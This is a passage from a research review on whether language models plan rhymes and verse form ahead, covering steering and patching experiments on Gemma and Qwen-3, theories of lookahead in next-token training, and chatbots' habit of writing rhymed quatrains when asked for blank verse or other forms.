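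The follow-up paper tests the newline with prompts that stop at the end of the third line, so the model has to write the whole fourth line. Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the newline of Gemma 2 2B while suppressing features for the expected rhyme. "Around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line's rhyme did not change to match it. One steered line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ends in the rhyme the prompt called for. The feature made the model write "around" at the next opportunity instead of composing a line that led up to it.

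Among lines that didn't contain "around", the number ending in a rhyme for it fell from 17 to zero under steering. The raw count rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of those lines merely repeated the injected word. An experimenter who injects a word and then counts rhymes for it has to exclude such repetitions, or the intervention will seem to have changed the plan.

Jacopin also patched the newline, which avoids having to choose the right feature. The patch replaced the newline activation at every layer with the one from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the third line. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a switch rate of about 1.4%. The original rhyme appeared in roughly 30% of lines with or without the patch. The newline activations of the two poems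 differed, so they carried some information about the last word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

This result agrees with Ma and Rui's results for the smaller Gemma 3 models, where patching the newline redirected the rhyme in at most 1% of samples. Jacopin presents improvisation in Gemma 2 2B only as an inference from failing to find a plan, and the result doesn't establish it. The patch leaves the last word of the third line unchanged, so later tokens can still get the sound from there. Patching that word as well would show whether they do, but not when the model turns the sound into a target.

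### Why some steering methods failed

Before using transcoder features as described above, Jacopin tried six other ways to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. Four selected features by how active they were or how closely they matched the target word. Another added the average difference between two rhyme groups, and the last replaced the whole activation with one from another prompt. All six failed completely. Jacopin originally concluded that only transcoder features could reveal this kind of planning. The July correction limits that claim to the methods tested, because Maar and colleagues had redirected rhymes with simple averages.

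The experiments differ in more than the method:

| Experiment | Model | Position steered | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacopin, average differences | Gemma 2 2B | Final token before the rhyme word | A chosen word becomes the most likely next word | 0 of 2,520 trials |
| Maar and colleagues, difference between two features | Gemma 2 9B | Newline before the second line | The line ends in the new rhyme family | 832 of 1,000 lines |
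| Ma and Rui, average differences | Gemma-3-27B | Newline before the second line | The line ends in the new rhyme family | 85–95% across layers 30–40 |

Jacopin blames the failed attempts on counting only complete success, so that a large rise in the target's probability could still score zero, and on adding a new rhyme without suppressing the old one. The scoring clearly mattered, because replacing the whole activation lowered the score of the model's preferred word by 9.72 logits, a very large change, and still counted as a failure when the target word didn't rank first. The lack of suppression is a weaker explanation, because the method used by Maar and colleagues subtracts the old rhyme's average, and so did Jacopin's own average differences.

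The position of the intervention probably mattered too. When Jacopin intervened, the line already read "And found a hidden passage", and a word that rhymes with "air" might not fit naturally after that. In the successful experiments, the intervention came before the model had written most or all of the line, so the model could choose words that led to the new ending. Any word from the new rhyme family also counted as a success. The models differed in size as well, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

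Jacopin later tried to repeat the work of Maar and colleagues, with mixed results. Steering cut the rate of the original rhyme from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, but made Gemma 2 2B rhyme more often. The results may be mixed because Jacopin steered at a fixed depth, about four-fifths of the way through each model, rather than at each model's best layer, which for the last word is usually a low one.

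### Changing only the request

Poetry systems have let users control line endings directly. *PoeLM* (2022) describes a model for Spanish and Basque verse that receives control codes for the number of lines, the syllables in each line and the rhyme scheme. CoPoet, also from 2022, let users specify a line's last word. In both, the user states the constraint separately from the verse. But a finished poem that meets a constraint doesn't show when the model began to work towards it.

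Among internal measurements, the countdown experiments by Dunefsky and colleagues come close to testing which part of the prompt supplies the target, because their prompts name the closing word. However, the experiments varied only the requested length.

Jacopin mentions that forcing small base models to use rhyme words other than their defaults cut the rhyme rate to between 1% and 26%. This suggests that such models have trouble with endings they wouldn't produce by default. The paper doesn't explain how the forcing worked, so the result can't be attributed to a failure to follow instructions.

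A direct test would keep the first line fixed, change only the instruction about its rhyme, and measure the target before the second line begins. No published experiment of this kind has come to light. Gemma-3-27B would be a good model for it, since it responds to both steering and patching at the newline. Suppose the first line ends in "night". Four instructions would cover the main possibilities, including the ABAB scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth:

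| Instruction | Line two should end in | A habit of writing couplets favours |
|---|---|---|
| Write a second line that rhymes with the first | "-ight" | "-ight" |
| Write a second line that does not rhyme with the first | Any other sound | "-ight" |
| Continue the poem with an ABAB rhyme scheme | Any other sound, with "-ight" returning in line three | "-ight" |
| Write a second line that ends in "stone" | "stone" | "-ight" |

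The instruction should come after the first line. The model can't attend to later tokens, so the activations on "night" would then be identical in all four runs, and any difference at the start of the second line would have to come from the instruction. With this order, the model no longer starts its line directly after "night", so the point at which a plan could form also moves. The experimenter would first have to confirm that patching at the new position can redirect an ordinary rhyme, because otherwise finding no effect could just mean that patching doesn't work there.

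The next step, as in the two-by-two test, is to copy the activation from each run into a neutral prompt and count the endings. If the instruction sets the target, the activation from the first run should produce rhymes in "-ight" and the one from the last run should produce "stone", while the other two should favour neither. If habit sets it, all four should produce "-ight". A probe couldn't replace the patch, because it might detect "-ight" in every run just from the model having read "night".

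The ABAB instruction is particularly useful because it delays the rhyme with "night" until the third line. A model that reacts to any mention of rhyming would plan "-ight" for the second line, whereas one that applies the scheme would plan another sound there and should target "-ight" only at the end of the second line. Measuring the target at the end of the first line and again at the end of the second would show whether the instruction controls the target's timing as well as its sound.

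The same experiment could include Jacopin's opening couplet in rhymed and unrhymed versions. The most revealing prompts would be those where the couplet and the instruction conflict, with a rhymed couplet followed by an instruction not to rhyme, or an unrhymed one followed by a request for rhyme. If the model plans "-ight" after a rhymed couplet despite being told not to rhyme, the couplet has set the target, even if the model later writes a line that follows the instruction.

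## Do models plan only where training made planning worthwhile?

So far, the habit account has explained only the target of a model's planning. On this account, a model represents "night" after a line ending in "fright" because "night" often follows. But training could also determine whether a model plans at all. The model would then plan ahead only in the kinds of text where planning had improved its predictions during training, and improvise elsewhere, even when the prompt clearly called for a plan.

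### Common tasks and common answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested how far training limits what a model can do on request. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks with a single correct answer, such as decoding a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. A shift of 12 is as simple as a shift of 13, but 13 is over 100 times as common online. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted by 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

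The study separates two effects, *task frequency* and *output probability*. GPT-4 showed the first when it scored 42% translating into the most common variety of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% for a rare variety. It showed the second when it reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence, but 53% of the time if it wasn't. Both effects have counterparts in planning. Ending a line on a rhyme is a common task, while following a rhyme scheme that nobody uses would be an uncommon one. After a line ending in "fright", "night" is a likely answer and "ledger" would be an unlikely one.

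Training a model to reason in writing weakened the effect of task frequency more than the effect of answer probability. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%). Task frequency mattered only when the researchers made the tasks harder. But the model's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

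A model can also succeed by recalling familiar answers. In most of the cipher tests in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), accuracy fell from the first letter of the answer to the third. GPT-4o's accuracy held steady only for English words with a shift of 3, the classic Caesar cipher, so the model may have memorised those answers instead of applying the rule. But a better instruction can partly make up for scarce training. The automatically written instructions in *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved accuracy most on the less common shifts, perhaps because they explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet.

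The early figures don't describe current systems. GPT-4 could count 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29, a rarer number in text. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters with 80.3% accuracy without written reasoning and 99.3% with extensive written reasoning, and two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. Accuracy this high can't show whether a model is still sensitive to probability.

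Decoding a cipher also requires no planning, since each letter of the answer depends on one letter of the message. These results therefore support the habit account only by analogy. Supporting it more directly requires explaining how training produces representations of later words.

### Lookahead as a by-product

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its *loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that came next. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, describe two ways training could lead a model to compute information at one position that is useful at later ones. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help at later positions, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens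 to be useful at later positions.

The two explanations predict different results when training can't reward preparation. Normally, the loss at a later token also influences what the model learns to compute at earlier positions, because later positions attend to earlier ones. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence in what they call *myopic training*, so the model learned to use each position only to predict the next token. If a model trained this way performs much worse than a normally trained one, the normal model was relying on pre-caching.

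They first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model reads random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and at each position *n* has to output

yₙ = xₙ with probability 1 − p, or
yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) with probability p.

The second kind of output is much easier if the model has already computed the sine at each earlier position. When p is 0.01, a given sine has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of never being needed. The normally trained model computed the sines in advance anyway. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. So training can teach a model to prepare for something that rarely happens, if no easier method works.

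Pre-caching mattered much less on ordinary English. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't use earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept (5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28), or about 94%, of the benefit of context. Breadcrumbs explain most of the lookahead in a model of this size. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, but the largest that Wu and colleagues tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

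Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third source, *circuit sharing*. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position will also run at others. In a model trained on Othello moves, they estimated how much each source contributed to the representations of squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next. Circuit sharing contributed most, with a 95% interval of 2.93 to 9.91 on their scale, and pre-caching contributed a little, with an interval of 0.55 to 3.05. The interval for direct training on the next move, −4.69 to 2.74, included zero.

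Circuit sharing may explain how "rabbit" became active at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Finding words that rhyme with "grab it" helps most just before the end of the second line. If a model learns to find rhymes there, the same computation may also run at the newline, even though training never specifically rewarded choosing a word early.

But the origin of a representation doesn't determine what the model does with it. The suppression test showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku was using its early representation of "rabbit". The by-product theory explains why early targets might exist without any general ability to plan, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use them.

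### How training can remove the reason to plan

During training, a model predicts each token from the real text before it, not from its own earlier predictions, a method called *teacher forcing*. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to look ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's example is a map on which several separate paths lead away from a starting point and only one reaches the goal. The model is given the whole map and has to list the stops along the correct path. An easy solution is to trace the path back from the goal and reverse it. But in training, the model is always given the correct stops so far, and from any stop after the starting point there is only one way onward, so it can predict nearly the whole route by looking up the next connection. They call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat",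 after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

Only the first step requires knowing the goal, and the shortcut leaves too little training signal to learn that step. Models with two architectures failed completely on new maps of the same kind. Such a model, guessing its first step among five paths, will reach the goal one time in five. Training the model to predict several tokens without seeing the correct ones in between solved the problem in some settings.

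Human-written couplets resemble this task in that the poet has already prepared the ending by the time the model has to predict it. The model can therefore learn to choose a good final word without learning to write a line that leads to one. Unlike in the map task, however, expecting a final word such as "rabbit" also makes some of the earlier words easier to predict, so training still rewards planning to some extent.

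Next-token training doesn't rule out lookahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's early computation contains about later tokens. In text generated from a formal grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. In path-finding tasks, it extended further, even in models trained only to predict the next token. The measurement doesn't show whether models use this information, but it suggests that how far a model looks ahead depends on what it learned to do.

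### What Qwen-3 models plan

Hanna and Ameisen compared several such skills in Qwen-3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their task for choosing between "a" and "an" contained 458 descriptions of occupations and objects, 353 calling for "a" and 105 for "an". Every model was right in more than 80% of the cases that needed "a". The two smallest always chose "a", and only the 14B model also exceeded 80% on "an".

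In a second task, models continued prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the correct continuation is "is 1". The smaller models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", but when the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the correct number. The smaller models could calculate the answer but didn't use it early enough to choose the verb.

Planning features for the noun affect the article mainly when it should be "an", as described earlier. Boosting randomly chosen features did not produce the same improvement as boosting the planning features. Boosting the planning features was much less effective when all other features were held fixed, and hurt about as often as it helped, so the plan must work partly through other features, which promote "a" or "an" before any suitable noun. In the 4B and 8B models, far fewer planning features were active when the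 model wrongly chose "a" than when it correctly chose "an", so their failures came at least partly from a weak or missing plan.

Training immediately rewards a model for planning the noun before it chooses "a" or "an". Suppose there is an 80% chance that the noun in a sentence will be "accountant" or "auditor". The best prediction for the next token is then "an" with a probability of 0.8, although "a" is more common in English. A model that ignores the noun will have a higher loss on that token.

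In the couplets, where the rhyme comes several tokens later, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines on 43 topics and explicitly told them to write only the next line of the rhyming couplet, with written reasoning switched off. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 4B model wrote "A love that grows beyond all doubt".

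To change the rhyme, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, multiplying the features for the original rhyme by −3 and adding features for another couplet's rhyme at seven times their usual strength. This produced the success rate of about 40% mentioned earlier. In the two largest models, the words between that point and the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain.

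To test whether those changes helped, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines, then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from either line, so the new wording did not seem to help.

Instead, the models seem to retrieve the rhyme late. When the researchers boosted features that signal the approach of a line's end, most models produced a rhyme more than two tokens early. Some circuits in the 14B model did contain a feature for a particular upcoming word, often when that word completes a phrase such as "in the night". When the researchers injected these features into children's stories, as described earlier, only about 10% of the outputs set up the word coherently, even with the 14B model.

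An instruction can also call for a word that needs no preparation. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a prompt that had led to another animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. "Small" and "curious" would suit many animals, so choosing the fox in advance would have had little benefit. The low rate could also be because the model used information from earlier tokens, which the replacement left unchanged.

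### The dispute over backward planning

Maar and colleagues found signs of backward planning in all 23 of their models, while Hanna and Ameisen found little in couplets. The choice of models explains part of this at most, because Maar and colleagues included Qwen-3 models. The studies also differ in how they steer and what they count as preparation:

| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
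| What the researchers change | Selected rhyme features | The average difference between two rhyme families |
| Conditions when the model completes the line | First line present, steering on | First line removed, steering off |
| Evidence of preparation | The new rhyme comes more easily after the steered line than after the original line | The intended rhyme appears more often than chance |

Hanna and Ameisen selected rhyme features with a rule that finds only some of them. The remaining features could still carry the original rhyme, leaving the model with two conflicting signals. Maar and colleagues used vectors that don't depend on identifying individual features, and chose the most effective layer and position for each model.

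The difference in tests probably matters more. Hanna and Ameisen keep steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completes either line. Strong steering could produce that rhyme whatever the preceding words, and so hide modest preparation. Their own results hint at such preparation. Without steering, the models completed steered lines with the original rhyme about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines, so the steered wording seems to have made the old rhyme less natural. The gap is partly an artefact, though, because the researchers had kept only couplets in which the model had rhymed successfully.

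The regeneration test used by Maar and colleagues is more sensitive, but it can't show how early the preparation began. If a line ends in "in the", the model may well supply "night" even if it hadn't prepared that word before reaching those two words. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with a model that prepares the last few words before a rhyme and writes the rest without planning it. Maar and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with those of Hanna and Ameisen.

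Differences in method may explain why the studies also seem to disagree about articles. Maar and colleagues could shift the choice between "a" and "an" in every model, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always chose "a". Maar and colleagues counted how often each article appeared across many answers. Hanna and Ameisen recorded only each model's top prediction for the next token, so they would have missed even a large increase in the probability of "an" if "a" remained the top choice after steering. Maar and colleagues' prompts also always included one example of each article, while Hanna and Ameisen's had a single random example, which usually contained "a".

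A shared experiment could settle most of the dispute about couplets. Researchers would take the same steered lines without the first line of each couplet, delete the last one, three or five words, and have the model complete them. If the new rhyme is still more likely than chance with five words missing, the model began preparing for it well before the final phrase.

### Planning learned piece by piece

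Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models acquire planning one task at a time. Whether a model plans depends on its size, on how complex and how common the task is, and on how much planning would reduce the loss. Small models exhaust simpler ways of improving their predictions before they learn to plan. A model may therefore learn to choose "an" because it plans to write "accountant", but not learn to plan a rhyme, and it may use separate mechanisms for each task. They also suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan, because the training text supplies "an" even when the model has failed to predict it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might increase that pressure, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

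Comparisons between languages fit this view. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models Spanish descriptions in nearly the same format as the English ones, which required them to choose "el" or "la" before a noun. No model recognised more than 60% of the cases that needed "la", and few planning features were active. Qwen-3 is stronger in Chinese, where a noun often determines the measure word before it, much as English uses "loaf" with "bread". In a test of only ten Chinese sentences, the researchers swapped planning features between sentences, and the measure word changed as expected in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest.

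The type of training also seems to matter. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base models were better than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing "an", while the tuned models were much better at choosing "is" in the counting task. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, because the sentences that test "an" resemble ordinary text, whereas instruction tuning emphasises mathematics.

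None of this isolates frequency as the cause. McCoy and colleagues compared tasks of similar difficulty and estimated how common each one was. Hanna and Ameisen did not measure how often couplets and article choices occur in training, and their two tasks also differ in how far ahead the model has to plan. Without an independent measure of frequency, one could explain any result by deciding afterwards whether training had made planning worthwhile.

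### A trained skill with a new target

The "an" result is a problem for the simplest version of the habit account. A model that just favoured the more common article would always write "a", as the smallest models do. In the larger models, a representation of the coming noun overrides this general habit. But "accountant" is also the usual answer to the question, so the plan still has a habitual target, which comes from a more specific expectation about nouns.

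To test whether an instruction can supply the target, one could prompt a model with a rule to use the word "otter" in place of "baker", followed by "Someone who bakes bread is". The usual answer is "a baker", but the rule calls for "an otter". Because the rule doesn't mention an article, the model can't copy "an" from it. If features for "otter" are active at "is", and suppressing them makes "an" less likely, the model is applying a skill it learned in training to a target that only the prompt could have set. A control prompt would mention "otter" but forbid the substitution, to check that the mention alone doesn't produce the same result.

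If the experiment succeeded, it would support the view that training determines where a model can plan, while the prompt determines what it plans for. An instruction could then direct a familiar kind of plan towards an unusual word, but it might not make the model plan in a form it had rarely practised. The results for o1-preview suggest that the unusual word could also cause difficulty, since unlikely answers still lowered its accuracy on tasks it had largely mastered.

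## What happens when the requested verse form is unusual?

Requesting a verse form affects more of a poem than requesting "otter" in place of "baker", which changes one word. The form governs how every line sounds and where each sound repeats. If training determines where a model can plan, then forms that differ from its usual verse should be hard to get by prompting alone.

*Metre* is a regular pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables. Its unit is the foot, and the most common foot in English is the *iamb*, an unstressed syllable followed by a stressed one, as in "upon". Two iambs make a line of iambic dimeter, four make tetrameter and five make pentameter. A *quatrain* is a four-line stanza, often rhymed AABB or ABAB, where lines with the same letter rhyme. *Blank verse*, the form of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, is iambic pentameter without rhyme. *Free verse* has no regular metre or rhyme.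 A *limerick* has five lines rhymed AABBA, usually with two unstressed syllables before each stressed one. *Terza rima*, the form of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, runs ABA BCB CDC, so the middle line of each three-line stanza rhymes with the first and third lines of the next.

A model's pull towards habitual form is easy to recognise. The model may describe the requested form correctly, choose a fitting subject and write roughly the right number of lines, which shows that it has understood the request. But it still writes rhymed iambic quatrains, whether or not the form allows them.

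A form can be unusual because few poems use it or because it differs from what the model writes by default. Blank verse is common in English literature, yet earlier chatbots had more trouble with it than with some much rarer forms.

### The default style of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for poems in 24 forms and styles on about 40 subjects. They compared the resulting poems, about 5,700 in all, with about 3,700 by human poets from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets.

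GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually wrote the right number of lines when the form fixes it. The median sonnet had 14 lines, the median villanelle 19 and the median sestina 39. All but a few of GPT-4's sonnets had exactly 14 lines, but a quarter of GPT-3.5's had 32 or more, usually because it had written several sonnets in a row. The human sonnets varied in length more than GPT-4's, sometimes on purpose. For example, one poet ends a 15-line sonnet by calling its last line a rebellion.

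In stanza, rhyme and metre, both models had a strong default:

| | Human poets | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanzas that are quatrains | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 65.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Mainly iambic poems, in a sample checked by hand | just under 40% | almost 74% | about 53% |

The two collections contain different mixes of forms, so the comparison is not exact. Four of the 24 categories (quatrain, ballad, common measure and pantoum) normally use four-line stanzas, and they make up 17% of the models' poems but 9% of the human ones. That difference is much too small to explain the gap in the first row. The clearest sign of a default is rhyme in forms that don't require it. Every aubade (a poem about dawn) and every pastoral that the models wrote had at least one end rhyme.

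In one case, the default replaced the requested form entirely. When asked for a limerick of social commentary, GPT-4 wrote five quatrains, rhymed AABB and mostly iambic. More often, the models went wrong by writing several proper five-line limericks in a row, which is why the median length was 25 lines. In those cases the request had set the form, but the model didn't stop after one limerick.

The instruction also influenced metre somewhat. Walsh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 wrote fewer iambic poems than GPT-3.5 because it was better at leaving the metre out of haiku, prose poems and free verse.

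### Blank verse that rhymed

In *ChatGPT*, a set of annotated conversations from April 2024, Davis (2024) reports asking the chatbot for 20 lines about breakfast in the style of *Paradise Lost*. The first reply had 28 lines, all rhymed and in the wrong metre. Davis explained that Milton's poem is in blank verse. The second attempt had 20 lines, but each had seven feet and they rhymed AABB. Davis then explicitly asked for iambic pentameter and blank verse, and most of the lines in the third attempt were pentameter. The third attempt still rhymed, starting with "light" and "night", and so did a fourth.

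The third attempt is the most informative of the four because the same instruction changed the metre but not the rhyme. The model had evidently processed at least part of the request.

The same thing happened with Longfellow's *Evangeline*, which is unrhymed and has six feet to the line. The model quoted the opening four lines correctly, so its own earlier reply contained a sample of unrhymed verse. It then wrote three imitations, two of them after Davis had pointed out the rhymes, and all three rhymed AABB.

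Yet the same chatbot wrote a correct villanelle at the first request. A villanelle is rarer and more intricate than blank verse, with two refrains that return at fixed places and only two rhyme sounds. However, the model can copy the refrains from its own first stanza, and its tendency to rhyme helps with the other lines. To write blank verse, the model has to give up its habitual target, a rhyming sound, and the instruction "don't rhyme" doesn't give it a new one.

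Language models also had difficulty with Walt Whitman's free verse. In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 for 300 poems each in Whitman's style, and most of the poems were in rhymed quatrains. When the researchers pointed this out to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and asked for something else, the models still usually wrote rhymed quatrains, though the paper gives no count. Ignorance of Whitman can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 reproduced five of his poems almost perfectly when asked to recite ten.

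The poems' subjects may have contributed to the result. The prompts set each subject with a summary of a poem by William Ernest Henley or Christina Rossetti, who both wrote mostly in rhyme. One summary was of Henley's "Invictus", a well-known poem in rhymed quatrains. If the model associated the summary with a rhymed poem, that association would have been a second influence toward rhyme.

Naming a poet in the prompt can change some features of a model's verse but not others. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, analysed 49 poems that GPT-3.5 had written in the style of ten poets. Forty-two were in four-line stanzas, and the imitations of Walt Whitman and Allen Ginsberg all rhymed. But four of the five Whitman imitations had unusually long lines, of six to eight feet, and three of the five Emily Dickinson imitations alternated between four feet and three, as many of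 Dickinson's own poems do. The prompts asked only for a short poem in the poet's style, without mentioning rhyme, so the results show how the model responds to a stylistic cue rather than the model failing to follow an explicit instruction.

### Defaults in other languages

Language models' preference for rhyme may not extend to every language. For *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months using prompts, criticism and revision to teach GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry. The model learned to write contemporary free verse, but the researchers couldn't get it to sustain classical rhyme and metre. They suggest that rhyme requires advance planning, which doesn't fit word-by-word prediction. But GPT-4 rhymed in English even after users had asked it to stop, which counts against this explanation. The model may have seen too little rhymed Hebrew in training. Hebrew spelling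 also leaves out most vowels, which makes rhymes harder to detect in text.

Chinese *ci* poetry is a better test of whether models follow instructions or habit, because each named form specifies exactly the number of lines, the number of characters in each line and the tones of those characters. Many forms also have several historical variants. In *CCiV*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on 30 forms. One prompt gave the form's name and a theme, and the other added a full template of the standard version. A poem counted as correct only if every line had the right number of characters.

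| Model | Name only, matches standard version | Name only, matches any variant | With template, matches standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 39.0% | 50.7% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4-plus | 42.0% | 51.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 68.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.7% | 80.3% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 58.3% | 30.0% |

When the prompt gave only the form's name, Qwen2.5-72B missed the standard version 38.3% of the time. In almost half of those cases (18.7 of the 38.3 percentage points), it wrote a correct poem in another variant. The prompt didn't say which variant to use, so the model wasn't disobeying it. Zhao and colleagues think the model's choice probably reflects how common each variant was in training.

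The models did break the instruction in one case. When the prompt named "Lang Tao Sha", a form with 28 characters, nearly every model tended to write "Lang Tao Sha Ling", a separate and more popular form with 54.

The template doubled Qwen-max's score, which shows that an explicit instruction can overcome such habits, at least in the stronger models. Habit can't have been Qwen-max's only problem, though. Only 11.7 points of its original failures were poems in another variant, while the template added 39.7 points, so it must also have corrected many poems that matched no known version. The template lowered the scores of several smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B did better when given only the name than when given the name and the exact rules, which suggests that it could recall a form it had learned but couldn't build one from a description.

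### Newer models

The failures on blank verse came from chatbots of 2023 and 2024. In March 2026, the writer Gwern Branwen asked GPT-5.4 Pro to rework a recent free-verse poem about a driver at a red light, and described the results in *Human Perception at a Red Light*. The model drafted ten versions and picked three: a sonnet, a poem in alliterative verse (which links words by their first sounds) and an unrhymed "split-screen" poem. The last alternates between a car's log messages ("Lane-lock active; distance maintained") and the driver's thoughts ("In rain, a boy combs sparks from out the keys").

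The driver's six lines are unrhymed, mostly iambic and ten syllables long, so half of the poem is in effect blank verse. GPT-5.4 Pro can therefore avoid the slip that Davis could not correct in ChatGPT. But this is one informal case, in which the model chose the forms itself and revised its drafts repeatedly. It could have removed rhymes while revising, so the finished poem doesn't show which target the model had when it began each line.

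A model can handle an unfamiliar form and still default to a habitual shape for the poem. The split-screen poem in the essay ends neatly when the light changes and the driver moves off, although nothing in the form required this. Another model, Kimi K2.5, proposed breaking off in the middle of the last line or leaving out the driver's reply.

Newer models also remain more regular than human poets in some respects. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) describes a detector that uses five features of form, including how irregular the rhythm is. Given one poem by GPT-5.2 and one by a human, it would rank them correctly about 96% of the time. For Gemini 3 the figure is about 83%. This suggests that models still have strong defaults of form even after the default to rhymed quatrains has faded, though a recognisable style doesn't mean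 that a model has failed to follow its instructions.

### Where the slip begins

A model may slip into familiar verse for at least three reasons. It may have planned for familiar verse from the start, out of habit. It may have planned for the requested form at first, with the instruction losing influence as the poem grew. Or it may be unable to recognize the form, since tokens don't show which syllables are stressed, and fall back on verse it can manage. Where the slip begins helps to distinguish the first two explanations, because an instruction that lost influence would be followed in the early lines.

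In Davis's blank-verse conversation, the rhymes begin in the first two lines of every attempt. Each correction came directly before the new poem, so its influence had no time to weaken. These rhymes fit the habit account well.

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, made the mistake even earlier. Zhao and colleagues print its reasoning for a poem in the 28-character form of "Lang Tao Sha". Before composing anything, the model recalled a famous example of the 54-character form and took its structure as the rule, so the written plan already contained the wrong target. A reader who saw only the poem might have concluded that the model lost control of the length while writing.

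Scores for whole poems are poor evidence of fading. In the Chinese tests, accuracy tended to be lower for longer forms (a rank correlation of −0.36 across the 30 forms), but a longer poem offers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each line right 95% of the time, however far it is into the poem. It will complete 77% of five-line poems without an error (0.95⁵), but only 36% of twenty-line poems (0.95²⁰). To show fading, researchers would have to count errors line by line and find that they become more frequent later in the poem.

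Results from Arabic suggest that a model can keep to the requested metre in a long poem but miss the requested length. For *Shaer*, Abbas, Fakih and colleagues (2026) trained Yehia-7B, an Arabic-focused model, on 109,070 classical poems labelled with their metre, length and content. The trained model used the requested metre in 93% to 97% of poems in every length group, but its accuracy in producing the exact number of half-lines fell from 98.4% for poems of one to three verses to 29.0% for poems of 11 to 20. However, each poem was assigned the metre that most of its verses follow, so a poem could depart from the requested metre in its last few verses and still be counted as correct.

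Terza rima would be a good form for locating a slip, because the two most common quatrain schemes part from it at different points:

| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terza rima | A | B | A | B | C | B |
| Quatrains rhymed AABB | A | A | B | B | C | C |
| Quatrains rhymed ABAB | A | B | A | B | C | D |

If a model asked for terza rima (ABA BCB) writes AABB instead, it breaks the form in line two. If it writes ABAB quatrains, the rhymes are correct until line six. A reader who looked only at the rhymes might think the model had followed the instruction at first and then stopped, when it had been writing quatrains all along. The stanza breaks would reveal the error sooner, since terza rima breaks after line three.

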